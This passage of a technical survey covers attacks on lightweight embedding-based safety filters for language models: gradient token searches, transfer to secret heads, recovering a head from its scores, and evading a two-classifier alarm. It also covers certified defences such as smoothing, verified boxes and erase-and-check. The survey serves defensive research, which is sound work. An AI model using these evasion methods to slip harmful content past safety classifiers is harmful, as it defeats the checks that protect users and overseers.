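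Spelling repair is riskier than replacing look-alikes because it has to guess. *Robust Encodings* (2020) avoids choosing one correct spelling by giving a word and its likely misspellings the same code before classification. The classifier is then unaffected by those typos, but it also can't distinguish real words that share a code. Ordinary spelling correction can also confuse real words. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a study of robots that follow written instructions, gives the example of "pan" becoming "pen" when the corrector's vocabulary lacks "pan". It also notes that correctors can miss words that mix letters and digits. A Singlish filter would often change valid words if it relied on a standard English dictionary, which lacks much Singlish vocabulary.

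A filter can also look for signs of disguise without repairing the text. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes flagging prompts with unusually few characters per token, since a tokenizer splits encoded text into short pieces. The check needs no extra model, but it cannot tell whether the hidden request is harmful. It could also flag harmless text in a language that the tokenizer splits into short tokens, so an operator would need to set a separate limit for each language.

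## Computed attacks and their transfer to other classifiers

People can write paraphrases, filler and misspellings by hand, but a program can also search for a text that gets past the filter. Such a search treats evasion as an optimisation problem. For an original text t and a classifier that gives texts a score s, the attacker tries to

minimise s(t′) over all texts t′ that still serve the purpose of t.

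The search can stop as soon as the score falls below the threshold, or it can push the score as low as possible. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) takes the second approach, because an input that one classifier gets wrong with high confidence is more likely to fool another.

A program can't directly check whether a text still serves its purpose, so researchers use a substitute test, such as a limit on the number of edits or a minimum similarity to the original. A search that tries thousands of texts will often return one that passes this test but no longer serves its purpose. For example, the prompts from the computed attack on HyPE had lost much of their harmful content.

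### Searching embeddings and searching words

With a linear head, the attacker can use a simple formula to find the best change to an embedding, which is to move it directly against the weight vector w by slightly more than the margin. But the attacker has to submit text, and there may be no text with that embedding. The attacker therefore has to search over real words or tokens, where no formula gives the best choice. There are more than 10⁸⁹ ways to append 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 30,000, so the attacker needs a way to guide the search.

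A gradient gives the most guidance. It measures how fast the score would change if each number in the encoder's input changed slightly. The encoder first converts every token into a vector. If the gradient at some position is g, replacing a token with vector u by one with vector v should change the score by about g·(v − u). One backward pass through the model gives this estimate for all 600,000 ways of replacing one of the 20 tokens. The estimates are rough because swapping a token is not a small change, so the attacker runs the most promising candidates through the classifier, keeps the best one and repeats. Researchers call this method greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG.

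An attacker who sees only scores can run a similar search, but has to submit each candidate to learn its effect. TextFooler works this way, so it needs hundreds or thousands of queries per text. Pass-or-block answers give even less information, because most edits leave the verdict unchanged and the attacker can't tell whether they helped. These answers are most useful near the decision boundary. If the filter passes one version of a text and blocks another, the attacker can repeatedly halve the difference between them to find an edit that changes the verdict.

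A random forest has no useful gradient because its score changes only in steps. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* notes that an attacker can train a smooth classifier to imitate the forest, then follow the smooth classifier's gradient.

### Why embeddings bunch together

These searches often use cosine similarity to check meaning, and some filters use it to classify text. This measure can mislead because embeddings often share a large common component that makes unrelated texts look alike. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) found such a component in every set of word vectors they tested. Word vectors are an older kind of embedding that gives each word one fixed vector. If they pointed evenly in all directions, their average would be close to zero, but its length was about a sixth to a half of the average length of a word vector.

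Averaging word vectors to represent a text makes the bunching worse. Each word vector is the sum of μ and a remainder specific to that word. Averaging leaves μ intact, but the remainders point in different directions and partly cancel. In GloVe, for example, μ has a length of 3.15 and the average word vector a length of 8.30, so two random words have a cosine similarity of about 3.15² / 8.30², or 0.14. By the same arithmetic, two unrelated texts of 20 random words each have a similarity of about 0.77. Real texts are not random, and modern encoders do more than average fixed vectors, so one has to measure the size of the effect for each encoder.

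Subtracting μ from every vector removes the shared component. Mu and Viswanath also removed the two or three directions in which the remaining vectors varied most, which partly reflected word frequency. On a scale from 0 to 1 measuring how evenly the vectors were spread, the correction raised GloVe from 0.065 to 0.6 and word2vec, another set of vectors, from 0.7 to 0.95. It also brought similarity scores closer to human judgements, with an average improvement of 4% across 21 sets of sentence pairs.

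Subtracting the mean embedding μ does little for a linear head, because w·(e − μ) + b equals w·e + (b − w·μ), and training can find either constant. It matters more for rules based on cosine similarity. If the shared mean accounts for half of every embedding's squared length, subtracting it lowers a similarity of 0.80 to 0.60 and one of 0.50 to 0, so the operator has to choose a new threshold. Researchers have exploited this kind of clustering around a shared direction to attack safety filters.

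### Three attacks on the same classifier

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tried three kinds of attack on one safety classifier, a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa. DeBERTa is a language model much smaller than most guard models, but this classifier was not a simple head on a frozen encoder.

The gradient attack, GCG, appended 20 tokens to each of 100 harmful prompts, and 47 of the prompts went from flagged to passed. Jailbreak templates worked only 1% of the time, which Leong attributes to similar templates in the classifier's training data. In the third attack, GPT-5.1 reworded each of 30 harmful prompts over 20 rounds, using the classifier's score as feedback. Only one prompt passed, with a score of 0.47 against a threshold of 0.5. GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, gave the reworded prompt the maximum risk score of 1.

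The 95% confidence interval for 1 success in 30 is about 1% to 17%, so the rewording attack clearly did worse than the gradient attack. It also made far fewer attempts, since each GCG step tests many candidates and Leong's searches ran for up to 250 steps. The language-model judge caught the one success, but one case is too few to estimate how often it would catch reworded prompts in general. There is more evidence on the gradient attack. GPT-4o-mini flagged 41 of the 49 prompts that DeBERTa passed after the attack, and only 0.7% of 1,000 harmless prompts. Most of the 20 language models that Leong tested as judges gave the harmful prompts about the same average score with and without the added tokens.

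These results may not carry over to a frozen encoder with a simple head. Fine-tuning may have made DeBERTa more resistant to templates and rewording, so those attacks, which had low success rates here, could succeed more often against a lightweight filter. The gradient attack needs only the parameters of the encoder and head, and a single optimised token was often enough against several larger guard models.

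### The argument for transfer

An attacker who has the encoder but not the head could train a stand-in head and attack that. Only a few encoders are widely used, and most of them are public, as are many datasets of harmful and harmless text. Heads trained on similar data should have similar weight vectors, so text that gets past the stand-in should also get past the real filter. If this is right, keeping the head secret gives little protection.

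For two linear heads on the same encoder, the cost of using a stand-in depends on r, the cosine between their weight vectors. Moving an embedding a distance D straight against the stand-in's weight vector brings it only rD closer to the real filter's boundary. The shift needed is therefore

D = margin / r.

The table applies this to the earlier margin of 0.3. The last column gives the cosine similarity between two unit-length embeddings that far apart.

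| r | Shift needed | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.955 |
| 0.8 | 0.375 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 0.2 | 1.50 | −0.13 |

At r = 0.5 the attacker needs twice the shift, which a heavy rewrite might achieve. At r = 0.2 the required shift is so large that the new text would have almost nothing in common with the original. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* derives the same factor for other classifiers, as an approximation for small changes. The fraction of an attack's effect that transfers is the cosine between the two classifiers' gradients.

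The attacker doesn't know r, so they can't tell how far past the stand-in's boundary to go. This is one reason to push the stand-in's score as low as possible instead of stopping at its threshold. Real edits also move the embedding parallel to the stand-in's boundary, which can raise or lower the real filter's score. The formula therefore describes the average result, and an attacker who tries several texts may get one past the real filter by chance.

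### Evidence from images

The closest parallel to a secret head on a public encoder comes from image recognition. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, attacked classifiers built by retraining part of a public model. They altered each picture slightly until the public model's internal features for it resembled those of a picture from another class. If the features match exactly, the attacker doesn't need to know the head, because any head will classify both pictures the same way.

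| Task | Layers retrained | Assigned to the attacker's chosen class | Assigned to any wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Last only | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | Last only | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | Last 6 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.4% |
| Flowers | All | 1.1% | 37.3% |

The attack worked best when the builders had retrained only the last layer, as in a lightweight text filter. Retraining every layer protected the flower classifier better, but this does not always help. When Wang and colleagues followed a tutorial that retrained all the layers only briefly and gently, their attack succeeded 87.4% of the time, compared with 88.0% when only the last layer was retrained. *Renofeation* (2020) also found that an attack designed for classifiers with a retrained last layer could fool fully fine-tuned ones.

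Copying another input's features usually takes a much larger shift than crossing a boundary. In the running example, the boundary is 0.3 away, but a harmless text with a similarity of 0.2 to the original is 1.26 away. An image attacker can cover such distances by changing many pixels by amounts too small to notice, and the nearest equivalent for text is dilution.

Wang and colleagues also attacked the public models with their original heads still attached, then tested the altered pictures on the retrained classifiers. Fewer than 0.3% caused an error. The original heads were built for a different task, so this result fits the prediction that a stand-in with an r close to 0 is useless.

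In *Headless Horseman*, Abdelkader, Curry and colleagues (2020) assumed that the attacker knew the public model but nothing else about the target, including which classes it used. Their attack raised the target's error rate from 22% to 66%. Random noise of the same magnitude raised it to 44%, so about half of the increase did not require a computed attack.

### How similar are two heads?

These image studies show that a secret head is weak protection when the attacker can control the features closely, but they don't show that two heads trained for the same text policy point in similar directions. Heads may differ because their builders used different policies or data sources. Fomin's results on held-out datasets suggest that classifiers partly learn features specific to their training sources, so two heads could have a low r even if each works well on its own data.

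A low r can also make transfer look harder than it is. Suppose two heads agree about one direction in embedding space and disagree about another, giving r = 0.5. If texts vary ten times as much in the first direction as in the second, the two heads' scores can still have a correlation of 0.99. Edits that move embeddings in the directions in which texts usually vary would then affect both heads almost equally. A tester should therefore measure how an edit changes both scores, as well as the cosine between the weight vectors. This takes little work, since it only requires training a second head on separate data.

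Attacks transfer less easily between classifiers that use different encoders. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) found that the gradients of different image models were often poorly aligned and could diverge further as an attack continued. This is less of a problem for two linear heads on the same frozen encoder, because their weight vectors stay the same throughout the attack.

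Leong tested transfer between text classifiers and found very little. None of 50 token strings that had fooled DeBERTa also fooled Llama Guard 3, which puts the true rate below about 7% with 95% confidence. Leong also tested transfer between versions of a larger DeBERTa model saved at different points in its training. Attacks transferred in only 2 of the 28 cases in which the second version had flagged the original prompt. These cases reuse the same ten prompts, so they provide less evidence than 28 independent tests would.

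Transfer between versions of the same model should have been relatively easy, so these results suggest that optimised token strings depend on fine details of the parameters. But fine-tuning had changed the encoder between versions. With a shared frozen encoder, the attacker knows the exact embedding of the altered text and is uncertain only about the head. Leong's results therefore neither confirm nor refute the transfer argument for that case.

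Adversarial images transferred better between architectures. In one test by Abdelkader and colleagues, the attack cut accuracy to 11% on a model with the same architecture as the stand-in, and to 24% and 26% on models with two other architectures.

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* shows that a transferred attack has more effect when the target's gradient is larger, and *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) found the same pattern in image classifiers. Regularisation, which penalises large weights during training, makes gradients smaller. But it makes a linear head harder to evade only if it also moves the boundary, for example by spreading the weight over more features. Such a change in the boundary is probably why regularisation raised the number of words attackers needed in Lowd and Meek's spam experiments.

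### Recovering a head from its scores

If the filter reveals exact scores, the attacker may not need a stand-in. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that a logistic head can be calculated from its answers. Rearranging the logistic formula gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b.

The attacker knows p from the filter's answer and x from the public encoder, so each query gives one linear equation in the head's unknown weights and constant. If the head has d weights and one constant, the attacker needs d + 1 equations to solve for them, provided none follows from the others.

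With embeddings of only two numbers, three queries are enough. Suppose texts with embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) receive probabilities of 0.924, 0.182 and 0.622. The left side of the equation is then 2.5, −1.5 and 0.5, so

w₁ + b = 2.5,  w₂ + b = −1.5,  0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂ + b = 0.5.

The only solution is w₁ = 3, w₂ = −1 and b = −0.5. Reflex-Guard's logistic head would take 385 queries.

Tramèr and colleagues recovered two-class logistic models with 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies' probabilities matched the originals' almost perfectly. They also trained a logistic model on Amazon's commercial service and copied it with 650 queries in 70 seconds. The attacker can choose all the queries in advance. When the target is a text filter, none of the queries has to be harmful, so they might look like ordinary traffic.

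This method doesn't work for tree-based heads, because their scores don't vary smoothly. Tramèr and colleagues copied individual decision trees, one with 1,150 queries and another with 4,013, by changing the inputs and observing which branch the tree followed. That would be much harder with a text filter, because changing a word alters many numbers in the embedding at once. A random forest would add to the difficulty because it combines many trees.

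### Defences against transfer and recovery

The simplest defence is to withhold the scores. Rounding them helps less. At two decimal places, a reported probability of 0.50 still fixes the left side of the equation to within 0.02. A score of 0.99 reveals much less, since the left side could be anywhere from 4.2 to 5.3, but an attacker can reduce such errors by sending more queries.

When Tramèr and colleagues used only class labels, their attacks on multiclass regressions and neural networks needed up to 100 times as many queries. At that rate, recovering Reflex-Guard's head would take up to 38,500 queries instead of 385. They could also choose any input, whereas a text attacker can use only embeddings that come from texts, which should make the search harder. However, a stand-in trained on the filter's pass-or-block answers can be enough, since one with r = 0.9 increases the required shift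 by only 11%. Withholding scores therefore increases the number of queries needed but doesn't prevent recovery.

Query limits help against attacks that learn from the filter's outputs, but not against text prepared offline and submitted once. Rezaei and Liu (2019), in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models*, demonstrated an offline attack on face recognition systems built on a public model. They created images that produced an enormous value in one of the model's 4,096 features and values near zero in the others. A linear head multiplies that value by its weights, so it picks the class with the largest weight for that feature with near certainty. Against systems that recognised five people, 87.8% of the images matched someone with over 99% confidence, using one query each. An attack that relied on the system's scores needed about a million queries and succeeded 76.1% of the time.

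A text filter is harder to attack this way because a harmful text has to keep its message and still be classified as harmless. Rezaei and Liu's images didn't have to depict anything, and matching any of the five people counted as a success. Filters that rescale embeddings to length 1 also rule out enormous values. For other systems, Rezaei and Liu suggest rejecting inputs with abnormal feature values. They also tested a head that compares features with those of the training examples. It rejected all the crafted images, but its accuracy was 95.6%, compared with about 99% for the ordinary head, and it accepted 7.4% of random faces that it should have rejected.

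Changing the encoder removes the attacker's main advantage. In *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019), Rezaei and Liu argue that considerably changing the public model is potentially the most effective defence. Wang and colleagues tried this by retraining their face classifier so that its features moved away from the public model's. Accuracy fell from 98.6% to 95.7%, and the share of attacks that produced the attacker's chosen class fell from 92.6% to 30.9%. But 91.5% of attacks still caused some error, down from 100%. The retraining took two hours instead of minutes, and a filter retrained this way no longer has a frozen encoder.

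An operator can use two different frozen encoders, each with its own head. Leong's transfer results suggest that this could stop many optimised token strings. Leong also tested an alarm that compares DeBERTa's score with a second classifier's. It goes off when the two scores differ by more than they do on 95% of clean inputs. Of the 49 prompts that DeBERTa passed after the gradient attack, comparison with Llama Guard 3 triggered the alarm for 37, comparison with Text-Moderation, a classifier from the same family as DeBERTa, triggered it for 46, and using both comparisons caught 48. Each comparison would therefore give false alarms on about 5% of clean inputs, and using both raises the total.

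The protection is weaker if the attacker has both models and optimises against them together. Leong tested this on two versions of the larger DeBERTa model. Of 13 prompts that both versions had flagged, 6 got past both after the attack. Leong's search used an imperfect gradient for the second model, so a better attack might succeed more often. Models that cut text into different tokens may be harder to attack together, but Leong did not test this.

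Leong also tried an attack that lowered the first score f_A while keeping it close to the second score f_B, so as not to set off the alarm. It minimised

f_A + λ(f_B − f_A)²,

with λ = 2. If the second classifier keeps giving the text a score of 1, this expression is smallest at f_A = 0.75, and lowering f_A further increases the penalty by more than it reduces the score. The attack failed on 14 of 20 prompts, and in 9 of those the first score ended up very close to 0.75. With another pair of versions, it failed on only 3 of 10. The sticking point comes from the formula the attacker chose, so a different formula could avoid it.

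A second encoder may also help less against fluent rewording than against strange token strings, because both heads may have learned to treat blunt wording as a sign of harm.

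## What certified defences prove

The success rates in the previous sections depend on which attacks researchers tried. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated set can alter the classifier's decision on a given text. It holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet, but only if their changes fall within that set. The set might contain all shifts of the embedding up to some distance, all edits that change at most six words, or all additions of up to 20 tokens at the end of the text.

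A certificate guarantees that the filter makes the same decision on every variant of a text in the set, even if that decision is wrong. If the filter wrongly passes a threat and that text has a certificate, the filter will also pass all of its variants in the set.

The operator sees only the message that arrives, not the attacker's original draft, but a certificate can still help. Suppose the filter passes a message, with a certificate that the decision would stay the same after any change of up to six words. If the attacker started from a draft the filter would have flagged, they must have changed more than six words.

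### Balls and boxes

For a linear head with score s = w·e + b, the simplest set is a ball, which contains every embedding within a distance r of the original. A shift of length r lowers the score by at most r‖w‖, so the lowest score anywhere in the ball is

s − r‖w‖.

If the lowest score in the ball is above 0, the filter flags every point in the ball. In the running example, with ‖w‖ = 4 and s = 1.2, the lowest score in a ball of radius 0.2 is 0.4, so the proof succeeds. The proof fails once the radius reaches 0.3, which is the margin.

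In a box, each number eᵢ in the embedding can change by up to its own limit rᵢ. The worst case lowers every number that has a positive weight and raises every number that has a negative one, so the lowest score is

s − (|w₁|r₁ + … + |w_d|r_d).

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) prove this rule for logistic heads in *Beyond Red-Teaming*. The probability rises with the score, so the worst corner is the only point in the box that needs checking.

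A box can be wide in directions where the head's weights are small. Suppose a head has weights 3 and 1 and gives a text a score of 1.2. The largest ball it can certify has a radius of 0.38. It can also certify a box that allows changes of up to 0.1 in the first coordinate and 0.8 in the second, since the score stays positive at 1.2 − 0.3 − 0.8 = 0.1. This helps if rewording mostly moves embeddings in low-weight directions.

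Both proofs are exact and take almost no time to compute. But they cover a ball of embeddings rather than changes to the text, and replacing a single word with a synonym is typically enough to move a short sentence's embedding outside that ball.

### Adding noise and taking a vote

A random forest has no such formula. Randomized smoothing can certify any head by turning it into a new classifier that decides by vote:

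1. Add random noise to every number in the embedding, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Classify the noisy embedding, and repeat this many times with fresh noise.
3. Return the decision that gets the most votes.
4. Use the votes to calculate a lower confidence bound p on the probability of that decision.

If p is above 0.5, the majority decision can't change within a radius of

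R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved this in 2019. With σ = 0.1 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.128, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.992. In the earlier measurements, even changes in punctuation moved short sentences by more than that on average.

Smoothing a linear head has no benefit. The noise changes the head's score by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ‖w‖, so the probability of the majority decision is Φ(|s| / (σ‖w‖)). Putting this into the formula gives R = |s| / ‖w‖, which is the same margin as without smoothing, but the operator now has to estimate it from votes.

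For forests, the method takes little compute because the encoder runs only once and only the head has to run for each vote. But with σ = 0.1 and embeddings of 768 numbers, the noise has a typical length of 2.8, more than the diameter of the sphere on which the embeddings lie. A forest trained on ordinary embeddings would be classifying points unlike any in its training data, so the builder would probably have to train it on noisy ones. The number of votes also limits the radius. Even if all of 1,000 votes agree, the 95% lower bound on the probability is 0.997, which gives a radius of at most 0.275.

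### Regions built from sentences

Because of the embedding gap, a ball around a sentence's embedding may contain almost no other real sentences, while paraphrases of the sentence lie outside it. Casadio and colleagues therefore tried to certify regions based on how people reword sentences. Their study is the closest match to a frozen encoder with a simple head.

Their filter has to recognise questions that a chatbot must handle carefully. One dataset contains 6,800 sentences, half of which ask, or may be asking, whether the user is talking to a machine. The other contains 2,917 queries, 1,417 of which ask for medical advice. The encoder is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and the head is a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. The head takes only 30 numbers as input, so they must have compressed the encoder's 384-number output first.

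The hidden layer means the score is no longer a single weighted sum, so the box formula doesn't apply. The study instead used formal verifiers, which are programs that try to prove that a network gives the same answer everywhere in a region. One of these, ERAN, uses approximations, so it can fail to prove a true claim. Another, Marabou, searches for either an exact proof or a counterexample.

They compared several kinds of region around the questions that the filter should catch. Some were small cubes, each centred on a question's embedding. Others were boxes just large enough to hold the embeddings of a question and several altered versions of it, rotated to fit the directions in which those embeddings varied most. For the robot questions in the table, the alterations were word edits, such as a deleted word or a changed tense. For the medical questions, the alterations were rewrites by Polyjuice,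 a language model that generates variations of a sentence.

The table shows the share of regions that ERAN proved, followed by the share of newly altered questions whose embeddings fell inside any region:

| Region | Robot questions: proved / altered questions inside | Medical questions: proved / altered questions inside |
|---|---|---|
| Cubes reaching 0.005 each way | 88.7% / 2.0% | 97.9% / 0.1% |
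| Cubes reaching 0.05 each way | 0% / 38.5% | 5.0% / 28.5% |
| Boxes around altered versions | 1.8% / 47.7% | 50.1% / 28.7% |
| One large box | 0% / 50.9% | 0% / 37.1% |

The smallest cubes were easy to prove but contained almost no sentences that anyone would write. The large box contained many sentences, but the verifier ERAN could not prove it. Boxes around altered versions of sentences did better than cubes of similar volume, especially for medical questions. With another verifier, Marabou, the share of these boxes that could be proved rose to 11.7% for robot questions and 61.6% for medical ones.

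The second figure in each cell counts all regions, including those that no verifier proved, so the 47.7% for robot questions is not the share of altered questions that certificates covered. The test questions were also variants of the sentences that the regions were built around, not questions on new subjects.

The filter may still be correct throughout a region that a verifier fails to prove. On the same network and the same set of medical boxes, ERAN proved 57.4% of the boxes, Marabou 82.2% and a third verifier, αβ-CROWN, 88.4%. A linear head avoids this uncertainty because the box formula always gives the exact answer.

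### Training the head so that proofs succeed

Casadio and colleagues also compared ways of training the head while leaving the encoder unchanged. One was to add altered sentences to the training data. Another was adversarial training. For each example, a gradient search looks for the point in its region that the head gets most wrong, and the head then learns to classify that point correctly. These are the shares of boxes that Marabou proved:

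| Training | Robot questions, boxes from word edits | Medical questions, boxes from Polyjuice rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.7% | 61.6% |
| Altered sentences added | 11.3% | 38.2% |
| Adversarial, within cubes | 41.9% | 66.2% |
| Adversarial, within the boxes | 45.1% | 82.2% |

Adversarial training made many more boxes provable, and accuracy on ordinary test sentences stayed within about 1.5 percentage points. The researchers conclude that adding altered sentences makes boxes harder to prove. The results for medical questions clearly support this, but for robot questions, adding misspelt sentences raised the share of character-edit boxes proved from 4.9% to 8.5%.

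A second set of experiments added paraphrases by the chat model Vicuna to the character and word edits. Adversarial training raised the share of boxes proved from 2.6% to 15.9% for robot questions and from 58.7% to 70.6% for medical ones.

Some of that gain came from flagging more harmless text. On the robot test set, recall rose from 91% to 99% but precision fell from 96% to 85%. With equal numbers of both classes, the false positive rate therefore rose from about 4% to 17%. For a much larger encoder, with 2.7 billion parameters, it rose from about 3% to 66%. All the boxes surround questions that the filter should flag, so a filter that flagged everything would pass every proof, and certificates for harmful text mean little unless the operator also reports the false positive rate.

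Discarding altered sentences whose cosine similarity to the original was 0.6 or less further raised the share of boxes proved, to 21.9% and 73.5%. But this also removed a third of Vicuna's paraphrases of the robot questions, and an attacker can still use paraphrases like those.

The proved boxes contained 21.7% of all the altered robot questions and 70.6% of the medical ones. These figures are close to the shares of boxes proved, as are those for the other networks in this set of experiments. The test sentences may be the same ones that defined the boxes, which would explain the match and fits the number of sentences in each set. If so, the figures are weak evidence of how many new paraphrases the certificates cover.

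A proved box can also contain sentences that the filter should let through. Casadio and colleagues call this an embedding error. They found it in at most 3 of 3,400 boxes for robot questions (0.09%) and in none of the 989 medical boxes. One misplaced sentence was a variant of "Are you a chump?", which the filter was therefore guaranteed to classify as a question about being a robot.

The low rate counts only sentences from the dataset's other class, and altered versions of them, that fall inside the boxes. The boxes may also have been wrong from the start, because some alterations changed the meaning. In a sample of Vicuna's paraphrases of robot questions, one annotator judged that 20% no longer deserved their original label and another put the figure at 24%, although they often disagreed about which ones.

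### Later work on boxes

In 2024, the same group contributed the first language benchmark to VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for neural network verifiers. They propose putting a small, verifiable filter in front of a large language model, because even the best verifiers can handle only tens of millions of parameters.

Kezins and colleagues adapted the boxes to three classifiers for toxic text, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned all three models rather than using frozen encoders, but their proofs cover only the final linear head. They drew boxes around the internal representations of 10,000 harmful texts. Whether they used one box or several, each classifier's boxes contained points that the classifier would let through.

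This result was partly inevitable. Some of the harmful texts used to build the boxes already scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the classifiers' thresholds. A box that contains a misclassified text can never pass the proof, and an ordinary test would have found the same mistakes. The boxes also described harmful text poorly. For the Llama classifier, a single box contained only 23% of held-out harmful texts.

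They also tried a probabilistic version, fitting normal distributions to the representations of harmful texts and calculating how much of the probability lay on the flagged side of the boundary. For one distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the score is normal with mean w·μ + b and variance wᵀΣw, so this too takes only a short calculation. The share on the flagged side was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT.

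An attacker can deliberately choose texts from the unprotected part, so these percentages are not certificates against attack. They also depend on how well the distributions fit. At the same threshold, the Llama classifier caught all 100 harmful texts in a separate test, which would be very unlikely if its true detection rate were 80%.

### Proofs that cover edited text

Other certificates avoid the embedding gap by defining the allowed changes in terms of words. Early ones covered word substitutions by putting a box around the vectors of all permitted substitutes and calculating how far each layer of the network could stretch it. The bounds become looser with depth, and most of these studies used networks with around 100,000 parameters.

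Smoothing scales better because it treats the classifier as a black box. RanMASK, a method from 2023, hides a random share of the words, classifies what remains and takes a vote over many repetitions. Its proof covers a limited number of replaced words, but no longer holds if an attacker inserts even one word.

*RS-Del* (2023) instead deletes random parts of the input, so its proof also covers insertions and deletions. Its adjustable decision thresholds let the operator accept more errors in one class in exchange for robustness in another. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extends this method from two classes to any number and applies it to text.

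Suppose the filter deletes each word with probability q, and the attacker replaces k words. With probability qᵏ, the filter happens to delete all k of them, and the original and altered texts leave exactly the same fragment. The two texts can produce different votes only in the remaining cases, so each class's share of the vote differs by at most 1 − qᵏ. The winning class keeps its lead if

lead > 2(1 − qᵏ).

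The same number of edits is safe even if some are insertions or deletions. At q = 0.9, even a unanimous vote, with a lead of 1, certifies at most six edits, because 0.9⁶ is 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is 0.48. Certifying more edits requires deleting more words; at q = 0.95, the maximum is 13.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods with RoBERTa, a language model that they fine-tuned on the damaged texts. The table shows accuracy on unaltered texts, the median number of edits certified and the median number of texts that the certificate covers. The results for each dataset are from the best of three deletion or masking rates.

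| Task (average words) | No defence | Word substitution, RanMASK | Any word edits, CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam (228) | 98.0% | 97.7%, 6 edits, 10³⁷ texts | 97.8%, 6 edits, 10³⁹ texts |
| Unreliable news, LUN (270) | 99.2% | 97.9%, 6 edits, 10³⁵ texts | 98.3%, 6 edits, 10³⁸ texts |
| Unreliable news, SatNews (385) | 94.2% | 90.1%, 7 edits, 10⁴⁷ texts | 92.1%, 8 edits, 10⁵⁵ texts |
| Film reviews (231) | 93.5% | 86.9%, 2 edits, 10¹⁴ texts | 88.3%, 2 edits, 10¹⁴ texts |
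| News topics (38) | 94.8% | 93.9%, 2 edits, 10¹² texts | 93.3%, 2 edits, 10¹³ texts |

For spam, at least half the messages had a certificate for six edits, with almost no loss of accuracy. Such a certificate covers a vast number of texts, but nearly all of them are nonsense, because the count allows any of about 50,000 tokens at each edited position. An ordinary paraphrase of a 228-word message changes far more than six words, so the certificate doesn't cover it.

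The method works best when the evidence is spread throughout a text, as in a spam message, where almost any fragment may look like spam. But whether a film review is positive can depend on one word, and a filter that deletes 90% of the words would usually lose a single threatening sentence in a long, friendly message.

Certificates can cover many more edits when the attacker can only insert words. If the filter deletes 90% of words and passes a message with at least 99.5% of the votes, that message cannot have been made by adding 43 or fewer words to a text the filter would flag. This guarantee directly addresses dilution, but an attacker can insert more than 43 words.

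Smoothing also helped against actual attacks. TextFooler cut accuracy on film reviews to 8% without a defence and to 54% with random deletion. On spam, the figures were 36% and 95%. The researchers counted any attack that ran for more than ten minutes as a failure, which favours smoothed classifiers because they are slow.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) improved the certificates by deleting a larger share of the words in longer texts. For a text of n words, the deletion rate is the larger of a fixed minimum and 1 − k/n, so a long text keeps about k words on average. With k = 22, a 1,000-word message loses an average of 97.8% of its words. The proof is harder because inserting or deleting a word changes the text's length and so the deletion rate, which means the algorithm has to check every combination of edit types.

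The mean number of edits certified was more than 50% higher on average than with RanMASK and CERT-ED, and accuracy fell by no more than 2 percentage points. The median number of texts covered grew by a factor of up to 10³⁰. In the spam results above, each certified edit multiplied the number of texts by about 10⁶·⁴, so a factor of 10³⁰ corresponds to about five more edits. The researchers acknowledge that edit distance is only a stand-in for changes that preserve meaning.

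### Erasing what the attacker added

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) proposes erase-and-check, a method that requires no random votes. The filter checks the original prompt and versions of it with some tokens erased, and blocks the prompt if it flags any of them.

If an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to the end of a harmful prompt that the filter flags, erasing the same number of tokens recovers the original prompt, and the filter flags it again. The certificate therefore covers every possible ending of up to 20 tokens. Certified accuracy on harmful prompts is at least the share of unaltered harmful prompts that the filter catches. This defence would have caught every prompt that the classifier flagged before Leong's gradient attack but missed afterwards.

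If the attacker only adds tokens to the end of a prompt, the defence needs just 21 checks, which is practical for a lightweight filter. The number grows rapidly if the attacker can scatter the tokens through the prompt, because there are more than 10²² ways to erase 20 tokens from a prompt of 120. Running time is the method's main limitation, according to the study.

Each check is another chance to flag a harmless prompt, and the study found that accuracy on safe prompts fell as the filter erased more tokens. The certificate doesn't cover rewording of the request itself.

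### The price of covering text

Proofs in embedding space take little compute, but they don't cover paraphrase. To extend them to paraphrase, an operator would need a limit on how far any acceptable paraphrase can move an embedding. Nobody can list all the paraphrases of a text, and the general sensitivity bounds discussed earlier don't apply to transformers. The largest shift among a thousand sampled paraphrases is useful for testing, but a paraphrase outside the sample may move the embedding further.

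Proofs over text cover changes that people can make, but the encoder must run on every version of the text. CERT-ED uses 1,000 random fragments to classify a message and another 4,000 to calculate how many edits the certificate covers. At 10 milliseconds per encoding, classification takes 10 seconds and the certificate adds 40. Batching the fragments reduces this time. Fragments are also shorter than the full message and so faster to encode, which helps explain why CERT-ED ran about three times as fast as RanMASK.

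Every incoming message needs a vote, because the proofs apply only to the classifier that takes the vote. Certificates calculated in advance for a test set don't cover the ordinary filter. Using 100 fragments would take about a second, but the confidence bounds would be wider and the certificates smaller.

An operator can certify the ordinary filter against a very small set of changes by testing every changed version of a message. A message with 200 letters has 5,000 versions with one letter replaced by another, which would take 50 seconds to encode one at a time. Replacing two letters gives about 12.4 million more versions, which would take about a day and a half to check.

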